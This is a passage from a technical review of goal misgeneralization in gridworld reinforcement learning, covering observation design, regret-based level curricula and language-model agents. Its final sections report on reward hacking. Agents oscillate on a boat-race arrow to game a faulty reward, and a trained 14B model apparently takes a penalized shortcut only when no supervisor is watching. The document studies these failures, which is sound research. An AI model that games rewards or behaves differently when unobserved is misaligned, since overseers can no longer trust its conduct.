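If the view is cropped to a 5×5 window centred on the agent to hide the edges, the cheese is out of sight at the start of 16 of the 24 training levels, so the agent would have to learn to go up and right until the cheese appears. In a test level with the cheese out of sight, that rule would send it towards the corner again.

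The last column of the table is the same in every row because "always go right" doesn't depend on the observation. If the cheese is always at the right-hand end of the agent's row in training, an agent with a blank screen could earn a perfect score. Under the offset encoding, an agent can imitate corner-seeking with a similar rule, choosing between up and right at random. In an open grid it ends up in the top right corner because the edges stop it there. From the bottom left this takes about ten moves on average, when the minimum is eight.

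To remove a direction as a possible proxy goal, a designer has to change what each move does. If the view turns with the agent and the moves are relative to its heading, going right on the map requires a different move for each heading.

### A direction that survived rotation

Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, tried changing the observations of agents that had learned a proxy. In their game Simple Zelda, the player starts in the centre of an open board and has to get a key and reach a door. The key and door are both on the left in the training levels and both on the right in the test levels. The trained agents rarely won the test levels, and recordings showed that they had memorized going left.

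Ye and colleagues then centred the picture on the player, cropped it, and rotated it so that the player always faced up. They rotated the moves to match. With this view the agent should not have been able to tell which direction was left on the map, but it still went left.

The researchers traced this to the small picture of the player. Rotating the image also rotated that picture, so an agent could tell from its pixels how far the view had turned. They replaced the picture with a plain square. They also started the player facing a random direction, so that an agent couldn't memorize an opening such as "turn left, then go forward". Replacing the picture improved the agents' performance in every experiment. In several arcade games, agents with the centred, rotated and cropped view also did better in new levels than agents with the ordinary view.

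This is unusually direct evidence about a proxy, because the researchers looked at where the agents went. But the experiments were preliminary, and an open board can't show whether going left was a goal or a habit. The more useful finding for a designer is that a few pixels nobody regarded as part of the task were enough for the agent to keep following the proxy.

### Agent-centred views in new levels

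Most experiments on agent-centred, or *egocentric*, views measure only how well agents do in new levels. In an egocentric view the agent always appears in the same place, while in an *allocentric* view the world does. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) used both in one gridworld. It gave agents an egocentric view because earlier work had found that this helps them generalize, and gave human players an allocentric one because the egocentric view confused them.

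In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained agents in a 9×9 room to follow instructions such as "put the picture frame on the bed". The agents practised picking up ten objects but practised putting only three of them on the bed. In the test, they had to put the other seven there.

Agents with a map-fixed view of the whole room succeeded in 40% of the tests. Agents with a 5×5 view that scrolled with them succeeded in 60%, although their training accuracy was 93% instead of 99%. The scrolling view made the training task harder because the bed could be out of sight.

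Switching to the small scrolling view gives the agent a stable place in the picture but also hides part of the room. Agents that can't see everything may have to learn more robust ways to remember. Hill and colleagues tested this with a scrolling window large enough to show the whole room at all times. The agents scored 64%, not significantly different from the 60% with the small view, so the researchers attribute the improvement to the stable frame of reference rather than the restricted view.

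They also considered whether the map-fixed agents failed because a carried object covered the agent and made it hard to find in the picture. Drawing the agent behind the object didn't help. Each condition had only five agents, and their scores varied a lot, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The same confusion of two effects can easily arise in MiniGrid. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that switching from MiniGrid's usual local view to its full view changes both how much the agent sees and whether the image moves with the agent or stays fixed to the map. A difference in performance between the two views therefore can't be attributed to either change alone.

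*Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (Charniak, 2020) used a grid almost identical to the running example, with 5×5 open cells surrounded by a wall. Each training level had its own start and reward position. In the tests, the reward was somewhere it had never been during training, and the agent had 100 moves to find it. Charniak repeated each experiment 20 times with new levels.

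| Training levels | Map-fixed view | Agent-centred view | Agent-centred view with built-in symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 35% | 89% |
| 4 | 26% | 88% | 97% |
| 16 | 28% | 90% | 100% |

An agent-centred view lets the network reuse what it learns at one cell when the agent is at another. With a map-fixed view, an agent that bumps into the left wall adjusts the weights for the cell it is in, which does little to help it at another cell along the same wall. In an agent-centred view, the wall appears in the same position whenever the agent is next to it, so the same weights apply. This view needs a larger input, which grows from 49 cells to 121.

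The last column adds a network that uses the same weights for all four directions and for mirror images. Whatever it learns about a reward above the agent also applies to a reward on the left. The network can't learn "always go right", which the agent-centred view alone would allow, because only what is in view distinguishes right from left. This may explain much of the jump from 35% to 89% after training on a single level, although Charniak did not test that explanation.

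The map-fixed agents did much worse than an agent that moved at random, which would find the reward within 100 moves in roughly four fifths of such levels. They must therefore have learned something that kept them away from the reward, possibly to head for its old position. Charniak argues that a map-fixed agent trained with the reward in one place will keep heading there, because moving the reward changes only a small part of the input.

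But Charniak made that argument about an earlier set of agents, which learned Q-values. Those agents mostly got stuck in loops, such as moving up from one cell and back down from the next, which is a capability failure. For the agents in the table, Charniak reports how many levels they completed and how efficiently, but not where they went when they failed. Their scores are consistent with a proxy goal but don't establish that they learned one.

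### Leaving the position in

If an agent-centred cue generalizes well, a designer might hope to add it without removing the map coordinates. *Before We Adapt* (Mesbah and Wu, 2026) provides some evidence about how well this works, although it studies *world models*, which predict the agent's next observation, rather than the goals agents pursue.

They trained models in one room of a FourRooms gridworld and tested them in the others without further training. One version received the agent's map position and direction. Another received the agent's direction and the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead, behind, left and right. A combined version received all of these. They divided the prediction error in each new room by the average error in the training room and took the base-10 logarithm, so a score of 1 means the error was ten times the training-room average.

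Errors grew in the new rooms for the models that used map position, while the models that used distances were much more stable. The combined version was in between. The new rooms differed in layout as well as position, so Mesbah and Wu also moved an identical room 26 or 39 cells across the map, and the position-based models still got worse.

Mesbah and Wu describe the distance observation as an optimistic case, since they chose it to be insensitive to this kind of move. The combined result is more relevant to proxies because the models relied on the coordinates even though they had everything they needed to ignore them. A policy might do the same, though this experiment can't show whether it would then go to the wrong place.

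Removing the coordinates can also make an agent perform worse. *Combining imitation and deep reinforcement learning to human-level performance* (Giammarino, Dunne and colleagues, 2022) trained agents to collect coins in a virtual field 160 metres wide. The agents first imitated human players and then improved by reinforcement learning. Agents that observed both their map position and the direction of any coin within 8 metres matched the human players. When agents observed only their map position, reinforcement learning could not improve on the imitation. Agents that observed only the nearby coins did worst, because they had no memory and, when no coin was near, their observations were the same everywhere in the field.

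The effect of the view on learning speed also depends on whether moves are relative to the agent or to the map. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) found that agents learned more slowly with a map-fixed view than with an egocentric one. With an egocentric view and moves relative to the agent, the agent only needs a rule like "go forward when food is in front". If moves are relative to the map, it also has to know which way it is facing, which the egocentric view doesn't show.

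### Hiding or randomizing the cue

A designer can also remove a particular cue without changing the frame of reference. In Keys and Chests, for example, hiding the inventory display would stop the agent from trying to reach the keys in it. But the agent would then have to remember how many keys it holds, so showing the number in a form that doesn't look like a key would be better.

An agent can often still locate a place after its landmark is hidden. Brown and Young leave the outer wall out of their images, but each image still covers the same 8×8 cells, so the agent can work out where it is from the position of its own grey square. If several cues are correlated with the reward, an agent that has lost one can also use another, as Ye and colleagues' agents did with the picture of the player.

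The way an observation encodes a cue can also change which goal an agent learns. The clearest evidence comes from a test by Abdel Sadek and colleagues in their maze where the cheese usually sits on a dish. When only one of the agent's yes-or-no input grids marked the dish, agents were fairly robust against the dish proxy. When extra grids marked it, agents trained in the ordinary way became much more likely to pursue the dish. The levels and rewards were the same, so the difference must have come from the observation. The share of levels needed to defeat a proxy, such as the 1% for the dish, therefore depends partly on the encoding.

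Randomizing a cue keeps it in the observation but makes it useless as a guide to the reward. In the 5×5 grid, the designer could pick two random numbers at the start of each episode, adding the first to every column number and the second to every row number. If the numbers range from 0 to 100, the agent can learn almost nothing from its coordinates about where the corner is, but the difference between its position and the cheese's is unchanged. The agent would have to learn to subtract over a much wider range of numbers than before, though "go up or right" would still work in every training level.

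The designer could instead randomly flip the picture horizontally and vertically, and flip the moves to match. The cheese would then appear in each of the four corners in a quarter of the episodes, so an agent that always headed for the same corner, such as by going up and right, would usually fail. But the cheese would still always be in a corner, so the agent could learn to look for it only there.

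Randomizing how things look can make learning much harder. Ye and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers replaced the backgrounds of games with random noise or video frames. The agents' performance fell sharply because they failed to learn a policy that ignored the background. A designer who randomizes a cue may therefore have to train for longer or accept a less capable agent. Randomization also helps only with cues the designer has thought of.

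### Supplying a missing variable

Sometimes the agent pursues the wrong goal because it can't observe what matters. In Key2Door, for example, telling the agent at each step whether it has the key would let even an agent without memory turn back when it reaches the door without the key.

The agent might not learn to use that value, however. On its usual route, the value would always be "yes" near the door, so the agent could ignore it, as the Diversion agents ignored their row. Similarly, the Monster Gridworld agents trained on short episodes collected useless shields even though they could see that no monsters were left.

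Supplying a variable therefore makes the intended policy possible, or easier to learn, but the agent also needs training situations in which the variable makes a difference. Without them, the new variable may even provide a new proxy. If the "has key" value always changes to yes shortly before a reward, the agent could learn to seek that change for its own sake, much as the agents in Keys and Chests learned to seek keys.

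### Describing the task in words

A designer can also include a description of the goal in the agent's observations. Starace's thesis, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces* (2023), argues for this approach. Because a reward is a single number, the same rewards can fit several tasks, and a sentence can specify which task the designer means.

A sentence describing the task can help only if the agent has learned what it means. If every training episode includes "collect the cheese", the agent can ignore the sentence because it never changes. The designer has to train the agent on several tasks with different descriptions, and those descriptions have to distinguish the goal from the proxy. An agent trained with both "go to the key" and "go to the door" is more likely to look for the object a sentence names.

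*Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2023) tested descriptions on three of the proxies that Langosco and colleagues studied: the end of the level in CoinRun, the corner of the maze, and yellow objects. The agents learned by imitating an expert's moves rather than from reward, so the results may not carry over fully to reinforcement learning.

An agent given the sentence "The goal is to collect the coin" still often missed the coin when it was no longer at the end of the level. Kim and colleagues therefore gave their agents a signal that changes as the agent moves. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, produces this signal by scoring how well the current picture fits the sentence. During training, the policy receives the sum of these scores over the rest of the expert's run. In the test, it starts with a target sum and subtracts each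 new score. The scores tend to rise as the agent gets closer to the coin, wherever the coin is, so the signal works somewhat like the offset in the 5×5 grid.

Agents given this signal did better in all three tests than agents given only the sentence. Adapting CLIP to the games improved the results further. The researchers also tested instructions that did not appear in training. The figures below are success rates relative to an expert trained on the test levels.

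| Test | Sentence only | With CLIP scores | With adapted CLIP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun: collect a blue gem in a random place | 64% | 77% | 79% |
| Maze: reach the red diagonal line, with a yellow gem and a red straight line also present | 21% | 33% | 38% |

An agent that just runs right will often hit the gem by accident, so the 64% doesn't show that the agent usually understood the instruction. In the maze, an agent that reached one of the three objects at random would succeed about a third of the time. The signal clearly helped, but 38% is weak evidence that the agent could tell the red diagonal line from the other objects.

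The corner proxy problem was also far from solved. With the adapted scores, agents reached 75% of the expert's success rate in the original mazes but only 36% when the cheese was in a random place. Random placement separates the proxy from the intended goal, which makes this test more direct than most. But these results alone don't show how many of the failures ended in the corner and how many were capability failures.

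The improvement may not come from language itself. In a separate gridworld task, Hill and colleagues compared agents that were told which kind of object to collect with agents that had to find out by trying one. They counted only episodes in which the first choice was correct, to avoid penalizing the agents without instructions for guessing. Both groups generalized well above chance to new combinations of colour and shape, and with enough training the difference became negligible. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, agents given a picture of the goal instead of a sentence did about as well as those with CLIP scores, provided they also received a signal at each step measuring how closely the scene matched the picture.

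The method also depends heavily on what CLIP learned before the experiment began. When Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with a smaller network trained only on the games, the agents' score in the original corner maze fell from 75% to 19%. An agent that follows such a signal can also inherit the network's mistakes. If the network gives a high score to a patch of yellow wall, the agent can learn to pursue that patch as a new proxy, and reading the designer's sentence won't help to find it.

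## Changing the levels the agent trains on

A designer can also keep the observation the same and change the training levels so that pursuing the proxy earns the agent less reward. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the levels prevented most of the failures, and that doing so in a larger share of levels helped more.

The researchers in that experiment already knew the proxy. A designer who doesn't know it must find levels that expose it and judge how many are enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied both problems, first mathematically and then in three gridworlds.

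### Average reward and worst-case regret

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the agent's average return over whatever mixture of levels the designer supplies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare this with minimizing *worst-case regret*, which is the agent's average regret on the mixture of levels where that average is highest. The procedure that picks this mixture is called the adversary.

Their theory needs a measure of how much true return an agent can lose by following the proxy. A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than C. In the open 5×5 grid with the agent in the bottom left and the cheese in the bottom right, the corner-seeker that goes up first loses 0.729 in true return, so the level is C-distinguishing for any C below that.

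Suppose a share α of the training levels are C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, a larger share β are C-distinguishing. Since training is never perfect, the theory assumes only that the resulting policy is within a small error ε of the best. V(π) is the average true return of policy π, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The theorem about average return states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that pursues the proxy optimally in deployment and satisfies

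V(π) ≥ max V − ε in training, but V(π) < max V − βC in deployment.

The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy in every level and loses more than C in each distinguishing level. It loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels, by definition, and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. Training could therefore settle on a proxy-seeking policy, but whether it does depends on the inductive bias, which the theory does not cover.

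The theorem about regret has no condition on α. If G(π; Λ) is the average regret of π on a mixture of levels Λ, then any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum satisfies

G(π; Λ) ≤ ε for every mixture Λ.

The minimum worst-case regret is zero, because an agent that sees the whole level can act optimally in each one. The deployment levels are one of the possible mixtures, so the agent loses at most ε there too. If the adversary finds a mixture that is only within δ of the worst, the bound becomes ε + δ. Conversely, a policy within ε of the best on every possible mixture has a worst-case regret of at most ε.

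The proof is short because it assumes that training makes regret small in every level. This is much harder than making regret small on average, and the theorem doesn't show how to do it. The theorem also limits only the reward an agent loses, not the goals it can have. With the discount of 0.999 that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, an agent that visits the corner first and reaches the cheese forty steps late loses only about 4% of its return. Training with an error of 0.04 could therefore leave that habit in place.

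### One level in a hundred

Suppose the agent always starts in the bottom left of the 5×5 grid, and the cheese is in the top right in 99% of training levels and in the bottom right in the other 1%. An agent that takes a shortest route to the cheese earns 0.99 × 0.478 + 0.01 × 0.729 ≈ 0.481 on average, while the corner-seeker that goes up first earns 0.474. The difference is only about 0.007, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best average may never correct the corner-seeker.

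An adversary would always choose the level with the moved cheese, where the same agent loses 0.729. If the agent adapts by always going to the bottom right and staying there, it loses 0.478 in the original level, so the adversary switches back to that level.

But the corner-seeker that goes right first passes through the bottom right on its way to the top right, so it has no regret in either level. An adversary with only these two levels can't train that behavior away. If the adversary can put the cheese anywhere, it can choose the cell directly above the start. The best possible return there is 1, since the cheese is one move away, and the right-first corner-seeker earns 0. The adversary therefore needs a wide choice of levels as well as the right objective.

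Training on the levels where the agent earns the least favors levels that nobody can solve. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in their corner maze, walls cut the agent off from the cheese in about 80% of the levels the adversary kept, for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of the ordinary training levels. The agents didn't learn to do well even in the ordinary levels. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because an unsolvable level has zero regret.

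### Sampling, replaying and editing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the training levels. All three train the agent with PPO, running 256 copies of the game for 128 steps in each training cycle.

The standard method is *domain randomization*, or random sampling. It repeatedly draws a new batch of levels from a fixed mixture and trains the agent on the results of playing them. If 1% of the levels in the mixture are distinguishing, they make up about 1% of the agent's experience.

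*Prioritized level replay* (PLR) keeps a store of levels where the agent's regret is high. The version used here alternates at random between two kinds of cycle:

1. In about two thirds of cycles, it draws new levels from the mixture and runs the agent in them without training it. It estimates the regret in each level and keeps those with the highest estimates, up to 4,096 levels.
2. In the remaining cycles, it picks levels from the store, favouring those with high regret, and trains the agent on them. It then updates their regret estimates.

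Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) explain in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* why the agent trains only on stored levels. If it also trained on new random levels, it could accept high regret in a few levels in exchange for a slightly better average. They prove that if a share p of training comes from a regret-maximizing store, and training settles into an equilibrium, the worst-case regret is within 2(1 − p) of the minimum, for returns between 0 and 1. This bound is 1 when p = 0.5, which any agent would satisfy, and falls to 0 when p = 1, so the worst-case regret is then the minimum. In their maze and car-racing experiments, agents did better in unfamiliar levels when they trained only on stored levels, even though this meant training on less data.

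PLR can only replay levels it has already drawn. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which also edits those levels. After each training cycle, ACCEL makes small random changes to the levels the agent has just played, such as adding a wall or moving the start. It runs the agent in the edited levels and stores those with high regret.

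The method assumes that similar levels have similar regret. A single wall can create an exception by blocking the way to the cheese, but such a level then has no regret, so it soon drops out of the store. In mazes without a planted proxy, agents trained with ACCEL solved nearly all the unfamiliar test levels, while those trained with PLR solved less than 80%.

Both methods need an estimate of regret, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two ways to calculate it. The exact way subtracts the agent's recent average return from the true maximum return for the level. In their version of Keys and Chests, finding that maximum required comparing 21,600 possible orders of collecting the objects.

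The other method needs no such knowledge, because it replaces the true maximum with the highest return the agent has ever earned in that level. This is closer to what a designer could do in a complicated environment, where nobody knows the best policy.

### How rare can the distinguishing levels be?

The three gridworlds have 13×13 cells inside a border. In the first, the proxy is the top left corner. In the second, the proxy is a dish that usually holds the cheese, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either the dish or the cheese. The third is a version of Keys and Chests in which ordinary training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

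Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10% and also tried 0% and 100%. They tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

| Gridworld | Share at which random sampling coped | Results of the regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | All coped at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | More robust than random sampling at lower shares |
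| Keys and Chests | About 10% | ACCEL with exact regret coped at 0.001%; ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random sampling |

With random sampling, an agent can play thousands of levels where the cheese is away from the corner and still learn to go to the corner. Training on the corner maze lasted 200 million steps, or about 6,100 cycles. If each cycle draws 256 levels, that makes about 1.6 million levels, so an agent trained with the cheese away from the corner in 1% of levels plays roughly 16,000 of them.

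Longer training helped only a little. In the dish maze, random sampling with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped producing dish-seekers after 200 million steps. With a smaller share of these levels, even 1,500 million steps didn't match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The regret-based runs took about twice as long for the same amount of training, because the agent also plays levels it doesn't train on, but the extra time is small compared with the difference in results.

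ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three gridworlds at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested. At a share of 0.001%, it would have drawn only about 16 distinguishing levels during all of training on the corner maze. But it could make many more from each one by changing the walls and the start position, and the adversary could then choose distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the original mixture.

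The edits in this experiment never moved the cheese, so at the lowest share of distinguishing levels the agent probably saw the cheese in only about 16 places outside the corner. It must have generalized from those to the rest of the maze, though not always completely. When the researchers kept the walls and the start fixed and put the cheese in each of 122 places, agents trained with some of the methods still earned little reward for certain places. The number of places an agent could handle tended to grow with the share of distinguishing levels and with more advanced methods.

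When the mixture contains no distinguishing levels, replaying levels or editing only the walls and the start can't help, because no level that exposes the proxy ever enters the store. ACCEL succeeded here only when its edits could create distinguishing levels, for example by moving the cheese to a random cell. It then worked with both exact and estimated regret. The designer didn't have to specify that the corner was the proxy, but did have to allow edits to change the cheese's position.

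The regret-based methods also compensated for observations that favoured the proxy. Agents trained with them did about as well when extra input grids marked the dish as when only one did, because the adversary still found the levels where the agent lost reward, whichever feature caused the loss.

These thresholds aren't directly comparable with the 2% in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues didn't test shares between 0% and 2%, so less than 2% might have been enough. They also counted how often agents missed the coin, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured reward. And CoinRun may be an easier case, because a randomly placed coin often lies on or near the route to the end of the level. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident and so learn that it brings reward.

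### When the estimate of regret is wrong

The poor result for ACCEL with estimated regret in Keys and Chests points to a more general weakness. The estimator can't distinguish a level where the agent never earns reward from one that can't be solved. For example, if the up-first corner-seeker plays the 5×5 level with the cheese in the bottom right, it never touches the cheese, so its highest return and its recent average are both 0. The estimated regret is therefore 0, although the true regret is 0.729.

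A single episode in which the agent happened to reach the cheese by the shortest route would correct the estimate. The agent's highest return would become 0.729, and the method would then keep the level. Exploration noise makes such an episode more likely, but it has to occur in the levels where the agent is most inclined to go elsewhere.

In Keys and Chests, the agent has to find several of the few chests quickly to earn a high return in a distinguishing level, which takes more than one lucky move. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think it rarely did this by chance, so the estimates for those levels stayed too low for the adversary to favour them. ACCEL could fill its store with edited copies of the wrong levels, which may be why it did even worse than PLR with the same estimator.

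Other common regret estimators have related problems. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested two on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task. One compares the best return so far with the critic's predictions, and the other averages how much better the agent did than the critic predicted, ignoring the times it did worse. The first was slightly correlated with how often the agent solved a level, and neither reliably picked out the levels the agent solved only sometimes. As a result, agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. Training on exact regret worked well in settings simple enough to calculate it, which suggests that the problem is the estimates rather than the objective.

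Rutherford and colleagues blame inaccurate predictions by the critic. The estimator in the three gridworlds doesn't use the critic, so this isn't why it failed in Keys and Chests. Estimating regret remains a problem in more recent work. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that computing exact regret is infeasible in complex environments because it requires the best policy, and *PACE* (2026) still describes the scores used in PLR and ACCEL as imperfect.

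Rutherford and colleagues suggest choosing levels by *learnability* instead of regret. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts in which the agent succeeds, so it is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. But if a corner-seeking agent never finds the cheese in a level, that level scores 0, just as an impossible level would. The method would instead favour levels where the cheese lies on some of the agent's routes to the corner. Training on those levels might teach the agent to turn towards cheese, and it might then do so in other levels too. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, nobody had studied whether training on learnability prevents goal misgeneralization.

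*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes a regret estimator that could do better. Its example is a gridworld with a key and a locked door. The agent can ignore both in most random levels, because the door blocks the way to the goal in only a few. Estimators that rely on the agent's best return miss these hard levels because the agent rarely solves them. The new score compares the critic's highest prediction along the agent's path, plus any reward already collected, with what the agent goes on to earn.

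This score might expose some proxies well. If the critic predicts reward near the corner whether or not the cheese is there, its prediction will rise as the agent approaches and fall when no reward comes, which gives the level a high score. However, Mead and colleagues also set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved, because a critic that overestimates reward could otherwise fill training with impossible levels. A level where the agent always ignores the cheese would therefore also score zero. They tested how well agents trained with the method solved difficult levels, but did not test for proxy goals.

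### Rewards and levels that the method needs

Training on rare levels helps only if the reward function is correct in them. In a gridworld, a reward for touching cheese is correct wherever the cheese is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that in a more complicated task, the designer's reward may be wrong in the same unusual situations that distinguish a proxy from the intended goal.

A regret-maximizing adversary could make such an error worse. With the faulty reward network that Michaud and colleagues examined, for example, the adversary would favour levels containing an object that removes all the goal blocks, and the agent would learn to seek that object. Under random sampling, the same error might occur too rarely to matter.

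The designer must also be able to produce the right levels. Random generation becomes less useful as environments grow, because it is less likely to produce the important combinations of features. Mead and colleagues found that methods based on replaying random levels fail in larger gridworlds, so they train a second network to build each level piece by piece as the agent explores it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that more capable AI systems will be better at finding the levels where an agent fails. That is plausible, but the system would still need a simulator that can represent those levels.

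The theorem about regret also assumes that the agent can see the whole level. Suppose the agent starts in the bottom left of the 5×5 grid and the cheese is hidden in either the top left or the bottom right, each four moves away. The agent earns 0.729 if it guesses right, but only 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.314 if it guesses wrong, because it then has to cross to the opposite corner. Its best strategy is to guess at random, which leaves an average regret of about 0.21 whichever corner holds the cheese.

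An adversary can keep choosing these two levels, although the agent has nothing more to learn from them. Meanwhile, the agent could have a regret of up to 0.21 in another level, where the cheese is in plain sight, without raising its worst-case regret. That would allow a short detour through a favourite corner. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that training can stall in this way, and proposes a stricter objective under which the agent keeps improving in other levels.

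Even the ordinary objective can rule out complete failure. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) proves that a policy that minimizes worst-case regret succeeds wherever success is possible, under two conditions. Some policy must succeed on all those levels, and the gap in return between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the differences among successes or among failures. With a discount of 0.999 and a limit of 128 steps, reaching the cheese is worth between 0.88 and 1, and missing it is worth 0, so the second condition holds easily. A proxy goal could still make an agent that minimizes worst-case regret take longer to reach the cheese, but couldn't make it miss the cheese altogether.

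### Asking a language model to judge

If the designer can run the agent in new levels but has no reliable reward there, a language model might supply one. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) tried this in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, using GPT-4 Turbo and the original maze game, with the cheese in a region around the top right corner. They trained an agent for two thirds of the usual time, then gave the model a sample of the agent's runs and asked how the goal might fail to generalize. 80% of the responses mentioned that the cheese and its location were confounded. This is modest evidence that the model can detect a proxy, because the prompt asked for such failures and the published example response is a long list of generic possibilities.

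The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere and asked the model which run it preferred in each of 1,800 pairs. They trained a reward network on the answers and used it for the rest of the agent's training, in the original levels. For seven of the ten region sizes, this agent earned more reward in the test than one trained on the ordinary reward, and it earned about the same for the other three. The feedback made no difference when the cheese was always in the corner itself during training. The new reward could favour cheese over the corner, but the agent was still training only in levels where both were in the same place.

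GPT-4 Turbo correctly judged whether a run reached the cheese 77% of the time, though it could solve only 10% of the mazes itself. Later models would probably judge more accurately. Even with a better judge, training would still need levels that separate the goals, and the agent could learn another proxy from any situation the judge consistently misjudged.

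## Language-model agents in gridworlds

Most of the agents discussed so far started with random weights and learned about their grid only through reward. A language model has already learned about mazes, keys and lava from text, and a designer can state the goal in words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* nevertheless uses the CoinRun experiment to explain how general-purpose AI models might learn the wrong goals. Experiments with language models in grids give some evidence on whether this extrapolation is justified, but most used grids designed to reveal faulty rewards rather than proxy goals.

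### A visible reward and a hidden score

Leike and colleagues' gridworlds include a hidden performance score that can be used to measure a faulty reward. If an agent earns a high reward but a low hidden score, the reward function rewards the wrong behavior.

A proxy goal learned under a correct reward wouldn't produce such a gap, because an agent that went to the empty corner would do badly on both measures.

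The boat race is a gridworld with a faulty reward. The agent moves around a ring of eight cells, four of them marked with arrows. It gains 3 points whenever it enters an arrow cell in the clockwise direction and loses 1 point per step. The hidden score is the number of clockwise steps minus the number of anticlockwise steps.

A full lap earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points in eight steps. Stepping back and forth on a single arrow earns 3 − 2 = 1 point every two steps, which is also 4 points in eight steps. The visible reward therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer laps, although the hidden score is 8 for a lap and 0 for stepping back and forth.

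Leike and colleagues trained small networks for a million steps, some with A2C, an actor-critic method, and others with Rainbow, an extended version of DQN. Both kinds of agent learned to go back and forth instead of completing laps. They were gaming a faulty reward function, since it rewarded this behavior.

In the lava grid, the reward is correct. The agent has to cross a lava lake by a bridge, which is moved one cell up or down in the test. Rainbow averaged −72.5 points in the test and A2C −78.5, compared with about 40 for a successful crossing. Some agents ran straight at the lava and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode, both of which are capability failures. Even a perfect score would have been little evidence about the agent's goal, because the goal cell stays where it was in training.

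### Playing without being told the task

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* turned these grids into text and tested four large models without training them on the grids. The prompt contained the grid, the agent's symbol and the four moves, but no goal or reward.

In one boat race, GPT-5-mini kept stepping back and forth on an arrow, even after noting that it was oscillating. The researchers count this as gaming, but the model never saw the reward, so it is hard to see how it could have exploited it. Its visible reward averaged only 9.4, while either perfect laps or perfect back-and-forth stepping would earn about 25 in the 50 steps allowed. A poor guess at the task explains the behavior at least as well as gaming does. Qwen3-235B-Thinking guessed the task correctly and earned a hidden score of 48.4 out of a possible 50.

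The researchers also told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, closing slightly more than half of the gap with the Thinking model. They conclude that an unclear task isn't the main cause of the failure. But the size of the improvement suggests that it is a large part of the cause, and weaker reasoning could explain the rest.

A good hidden score can also be misleading. In a grid that tests whether agents avoid being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41 because it mistook the cell that could shut it down for an item to collect and walked straight onto it.

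None of the four models handled the lava grid reliably, and their average scores on it ranged from −55 to −7. In one failed run, GPT-5-mini had the right goal but lacked the skill to reach it. It planned a sensible route around the lava, then lost track of which column it was in and stepped into the lava.

### Training on the visible reward

The researchers then trained four smaller models, versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the grids. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. The model plays several episodes from the same start, here four, and GRPO computes each episode's advantage as

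A = (R − average R of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Before training, all four models scored near the bottom in every grid.

| Grid | Is the visible reward correct? | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| Boat race | No | 7B and 14B: visible reward about 22, hidden score about 0 |
| Absent supervisor | No | 7B: about 25 visible and 10 hidden in two of three runs; 14B: about 40 and 25 |
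| Lava | Yes | All sizes learned to reach the goal |
| Island | Yes | 1.5B to 7B headed for the water; one 14B run scored about 45 |

In the absent supervisor grid, a shortcut to the goal crosses a penalty cell. The agent loses 30 points for crossing it only when a supervisor is present, which happens in half the episodes. The hidden score subtracts the 30 points either way. An agent that takes the shortcut in every unsupervised episode therefore has an average gap of 15 points between its reward and its hidden score. Both the 7B and 14B models have this gap.

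They must have behaved differently with the supervisor present, however. The goal is worth 50 points, so an agent that always took the shortcut would average less than 50 − 15 = 35 points of visible reward. The 14B model earned about 40, so it must usually have gone the long way when supervised. It seems to have learned to avoid the shortcut only when the supervisor was there, which maximises the visible reward. Its training stopped early for lack of computing power, but more training on the same reward would not favour a different policy.

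### Remedies that left the reward alone

The researchers describe these failures as a problem of exploration. In their account, the models know enough to find a rewarding strategy immediately, and they settle on it before they come across the safe one. They tried several remedies:

- a training method that assigns credit to individual steps by comparing different moves from the same state
- a prompt that encouraged the model to explore and to question the obvious move
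- a history of ten past steps instead of two
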